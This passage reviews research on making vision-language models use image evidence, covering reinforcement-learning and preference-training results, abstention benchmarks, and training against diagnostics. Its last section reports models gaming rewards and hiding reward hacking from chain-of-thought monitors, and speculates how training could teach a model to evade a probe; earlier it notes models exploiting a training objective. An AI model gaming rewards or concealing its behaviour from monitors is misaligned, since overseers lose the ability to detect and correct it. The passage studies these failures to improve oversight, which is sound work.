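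*PAPO* (2025) trains a model to depend on the image by increasing the difference between its word probabilities for the original image and those for a partly masked copy. This discourages answers that ignore the image altogether. But as the edited animals showed, a model can use an image mainly to recognize a familiar thing and then give the usual count. Training can also increase the difference by making the model's output for the masked copy strange, without improving its output for the original. *PAPO* reports that models exploited the objective and adds a term to limit this.

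### What limits reinforcement learning

Yang and colleagues compared their own method, GRAD, with plain GRPO, VPPO and OPAD on two sizes of Qwen3-VL. Plain GRPO used a reward for the final answer. VPPO gives more weight to the words in a response that depend on the image. OPAD adjusts attention directly, preserving the attention patterns of successful attempts and moving away from those of failed ones. The table gives scores on tests of basic perception and mathematics with figures, and the average over seven benchmarks.

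| Training | PerceptionBench, 2B | PerceptionBench, 4B | MATH-Vision, 2B | MATH-Vision, 4B | Average, 2B | Average, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 24.8 | 13.5 | 30.3 | 44.0 | 54.6 |
| GRPO | 21.3 | 25.7 | 18.1 | 37.1 | 46.5 | 57.0 |
| Vision-SR1 | 23.7 | 29.1 | 20.7 | 38.2 | 47.9 | 58.2 |
| VPPO | 22.8 | 25.9 | 19.1 | 35.5 | 47.3 | 57.5 |
| OPAD | 20.3 | 25.1 | 16.1 | 37.8 | 46.1 | 57.3 |
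| GRAD | 24.4 | 27.9 | 21.1 | 40.5 | 49.4 | 59.5 |

GRPO raised mathematics scores by 4.6 and 6.8 points but hardly changed perception scores. Across benchmarks, gains from reinforcement learning were smaller where a better image description could fix more of the original model's errors, and larger where stronger reasoning could fix more of the correctable errors. The benchmarks also differ in how closely they resemble the training questions, so these trends don't prove that poor perception caused the smaller gains.

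Yang and colleagues explain the pattern by the path that the training signal takes. Let a be the attention weights on the visual tokens, h the visual information that those weights collect, and z the logits. For a training loss L, the effect on attention is

∇ₐL = (∂h/∂a)ᵀ (∂z/∂h)ᵀ ∇_zL

A reward for the final answer reaches the attention weights only through the logits and then h, and no term in the objective evaluates the attention itself. But training adjusts every earlier part of a network through a chain like this, so the formula alone doesn't show that the signal is too weak to train the attention.

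The experiments provide some support for this. Giving more weight to *Vision-SR1*'s description reward did not consistently produce larger gains on the benchmarks limited by perception. Giving more weight to OPAD's attention term did reduce the disadvantage of those benchmarks. However, OPAD's average score was close to GRPO's, possibly because OPAD moves the model away from the attention pattern of any failed attempt, even if the model attended to the right place and then made a reasoning mistake.

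GRAD is designed to avoid this. From eight attempts at a question, it selects the one with the highest reward, or the shortest if several tie. It then moves the attention of the below-average attempts toward that of the selected one. On the 2B model, applying this to all tokens instead of only the visual ones lowered the average from 49.4 to 47.9. Also choosing the target attempt at random lowered it to 45.5, below plain GRPO.

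The target still depends on the final answer. If the model guessed "yellow" correctly in its best attempt while attending to a leaf, GRAD trains it to attend to the leaf in the other attempts too. Choosing the shortest attempt might favor such guesses. The study also used one random seed, so differences of a point or so may not be reliable.

All of these scores measure accuracy, so a model could improve on every benchmark in the table and still give confident answers when the visual evidence is missing.

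### Two attempts that backfired

Hong and Quan tried to train this habit out of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. Their first attempt used 3,087 pairs. In each pair, the preferred response was the model's answer to the real photograph, and the rejected one was its response to a black image.

The model invented content for 99.7 percent of black images, up from 45.8 percent, while its accuracy on real photographs fell from 72.1 to 71.1 percent. Hong and Quan conclude that the model memorized the preferred text without making better use of the image.

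The way the researchers chose the pairs offers a simpler explanation. They used the flawed test, which had counted many refusals as fabrications. On the evaluation questions, about 65 percent of the responses it flagged from this model were refusals. If the training questions were similar, most of the rejected responses were also refusals, and the training taught the model to answer instead of declining.

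After the training, the model almost stopped declining to answer, but one of the diagnostic scores would have suggested that the training had worked. Latent anomaly detection, a measure of the model's sensitivity to a missing image, rose from 3.85 to 9.04. It measures how much more probable sentences such as "The image is completely black" become when the image is black. Because the score is a difference, it can also rise when such sentences become much less probable with a real photograph.

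The second attempt trained the model to prefer successful step-by-step reasoning over its original hallucinated answers. Accuracy fell by 10.7 points, to 61.4 percent. Complex reasoning improved by 24.0 points, but accuracy on POPE's yes-or-no questions fell from 85.4 to 46.3 percent. Hong and Quan attribute this drop to the model becoming more cautious in general, which made "no" the safer answer.

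Caution can't fully explain why the trained model denied more objects in one test. In another, the researchers replaced the photograph with an unrelated one, and the model asserted objects that weren't there in 49.2 percent of cases, up from 15.1 percent.

Training on responses may still be useful despite these failures. Qwen3-VL's frequent refusals may result from its post-training, and other researchers have produced very high refusal rates with the same kind of preference training.

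### Learning to decline

Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MoHoBench*, tested whether 28 models decline questions that an image can't answer. The benchmark has 12,158 questions of four types:

- *Context dependent:* the answer requires information outside the image, such as why elephants have gathered by the water.
- *False premise:* the question assumes something that the image contradicts, such as a blizzard in a scene without snow.
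- *Subjective or philosophical:* for example, whether a scene evokes the interconnectedness of all living beings.
- *Vague:* the question refers to "the thing" without making clear which thing.

On average, the models declined 21.3 percent of the questions. Llama-3.2-90B declined the most, at 55.3 percent, and QVQ-72B the fewest, at 7.4 percent. These rates are low partly because Zhu and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer.

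Nearly a third of the benchmark's questions are subjective or philosophical, and most models declined fewer than about 5 percent of those. Answering them isn't necessarily dishonest, because a model can interpret a scene without claiming to have evidence it lacks.

Declining can also depend on vision. A model can reject the question about the blizzard only if it detects that there is no snow. When Zhu and colleagues added noise to the images, five models generally declined less often. One explanation is that the noise hid the details that had made some questions look wrong. If so, a failure to decline can be a representation failure, and training the model to be more modest wouldn't fix the cause.

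Such training raised the share of questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined from 28.9 percent to between 97.5 and 99.6 percent, depending on the method. But the average quality of its explanations, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 7.0 to 6.2 with DPO and to 3.1 with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example responses. A score of 3 or less means that the model gave no reason. Part of the decline may have come from the model having to explain many more refusals, including harder ones.

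A model that refused everything would score 100 percent, because every question in the benchmark is unanswerable. To discourage blanket refusal, the researchers mixed in an equal amount of *RLHF-V* data. Scores on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, fell by at most 3.1 points, so the model hadn't begun to refuse everything. But MMMU doesn't test whether a model refuses simple questions about photographs. A better measure would be

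useful abstention = refusal rate on unanswerable questions − refusal rate on answerable questions

A model that always refuses scores zero. An evaluator could separate abstention from differences in wording by asking for the color of a banana when it is clearly visible, when it is heavily blurred and when it is outside the frame.

Removing the image gives a cleaner test of honesty, because the encoder can't be at fault when it has nothing to encode. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that after it removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, its o3 model still gave confident answers 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5. A developer can therefore greatly reduce one kind of fabrication, but this test doesn't measure how often GPT-5 declines to answer when an image is present and its encoder has lost the relevant detail.

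Developers can also make a system abstain without retraining the model. Hong and Quan ranked each model's answers by how strongly the model reacted to a black image, then kept only the top half. Average accuracy rose by 4.7 points, while keeping a random half lowered it by 0.2 points. Accuracy rose from 72.1 to 81.6 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but fell by 0.7 points for Pixtral-12B, which often fabricates answers. The method needs extra runs with a black image and leaves half of the questions unanswered.

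### Training against a diagnostic

If a probe can detect unused evidence, a developer might want to reward the model for agreeing with the probe. Experience with written reasoning suggests that this is risky. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high reward through a shortcut the developers didn't intend) also applied to the model's written reasoning.

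Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks also grew by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2). In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout, which is evidence that the penalty caused the change.

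Zvi argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should train a model only on its final output, never on its method or on the technique used to detect misbehavior, because otherwise the model learns to defeat the technique.

The evidence for such a strict rule is mixed. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, found that including a monitor of written reasoning in the reward could produce more capable and better-aligned agents when the optimization was light. With stronger optimization, as Zvi recounts, models learned to hide their intent.

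Training against a probe could fail in a similar way. Suppose a developer penalizes the model whenever the probe detects "blue" and the model answers "yellow." The developer wants the model to answer "blue," but the model would also avoid the penalty if training removed "blue" from the activations the probe reads. The penalty could then turn a utilization failure into a representation failure, or at least into something the probe can't distinguish from one.

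Rewarding the model for a positive probe reading has the opposite weakness. The linear probe in the earlier example gave the first number in a vector a weight of 1.5, so raising that number by 2 adds 3 to the probe's score. If the change doesn't affect what later layers compute, the probe will classify the banana as blue with higher confidence, but the model will still answer "yellow."

Google's result doesn't show that either of these things would happen. It concerns text, which a model can change while still taking the same shortcut, whereas a probe may read states that the model needs for its answer. The probe's location also matters. In the standard design, a probe on the visual tokens would keep working if the developer freezes the encoder and connector, because training the language model can't then change those tokens. The language model could still learn to ignore the information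 the probe finds.

Methods such as OPAD and GRAD already train on internal states, because they adjust attention directly. Yang and colleagues give an example where GRAD moved attention from a fish's eye to its tail, the part that mattered for the question. This is weak evidence of better perception, because GRAD trains attention directly. They also measured the share of errors that a better image description could correct, which fell on five of seven benchmarks after training with GRAD and on two after plain GRPO. This evidence is more independent, because neither method trained on that measure.

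A developer who uses a probe as a reward can likewise keep other tests out of training. After training, researchers could fit a new probe to the changed internal states and check the model's answers on edited image pairs it has never seen. If the original probe's score rises but the model still calls blue bananas in these images yellow, the training has not improved its use of visual evidence.
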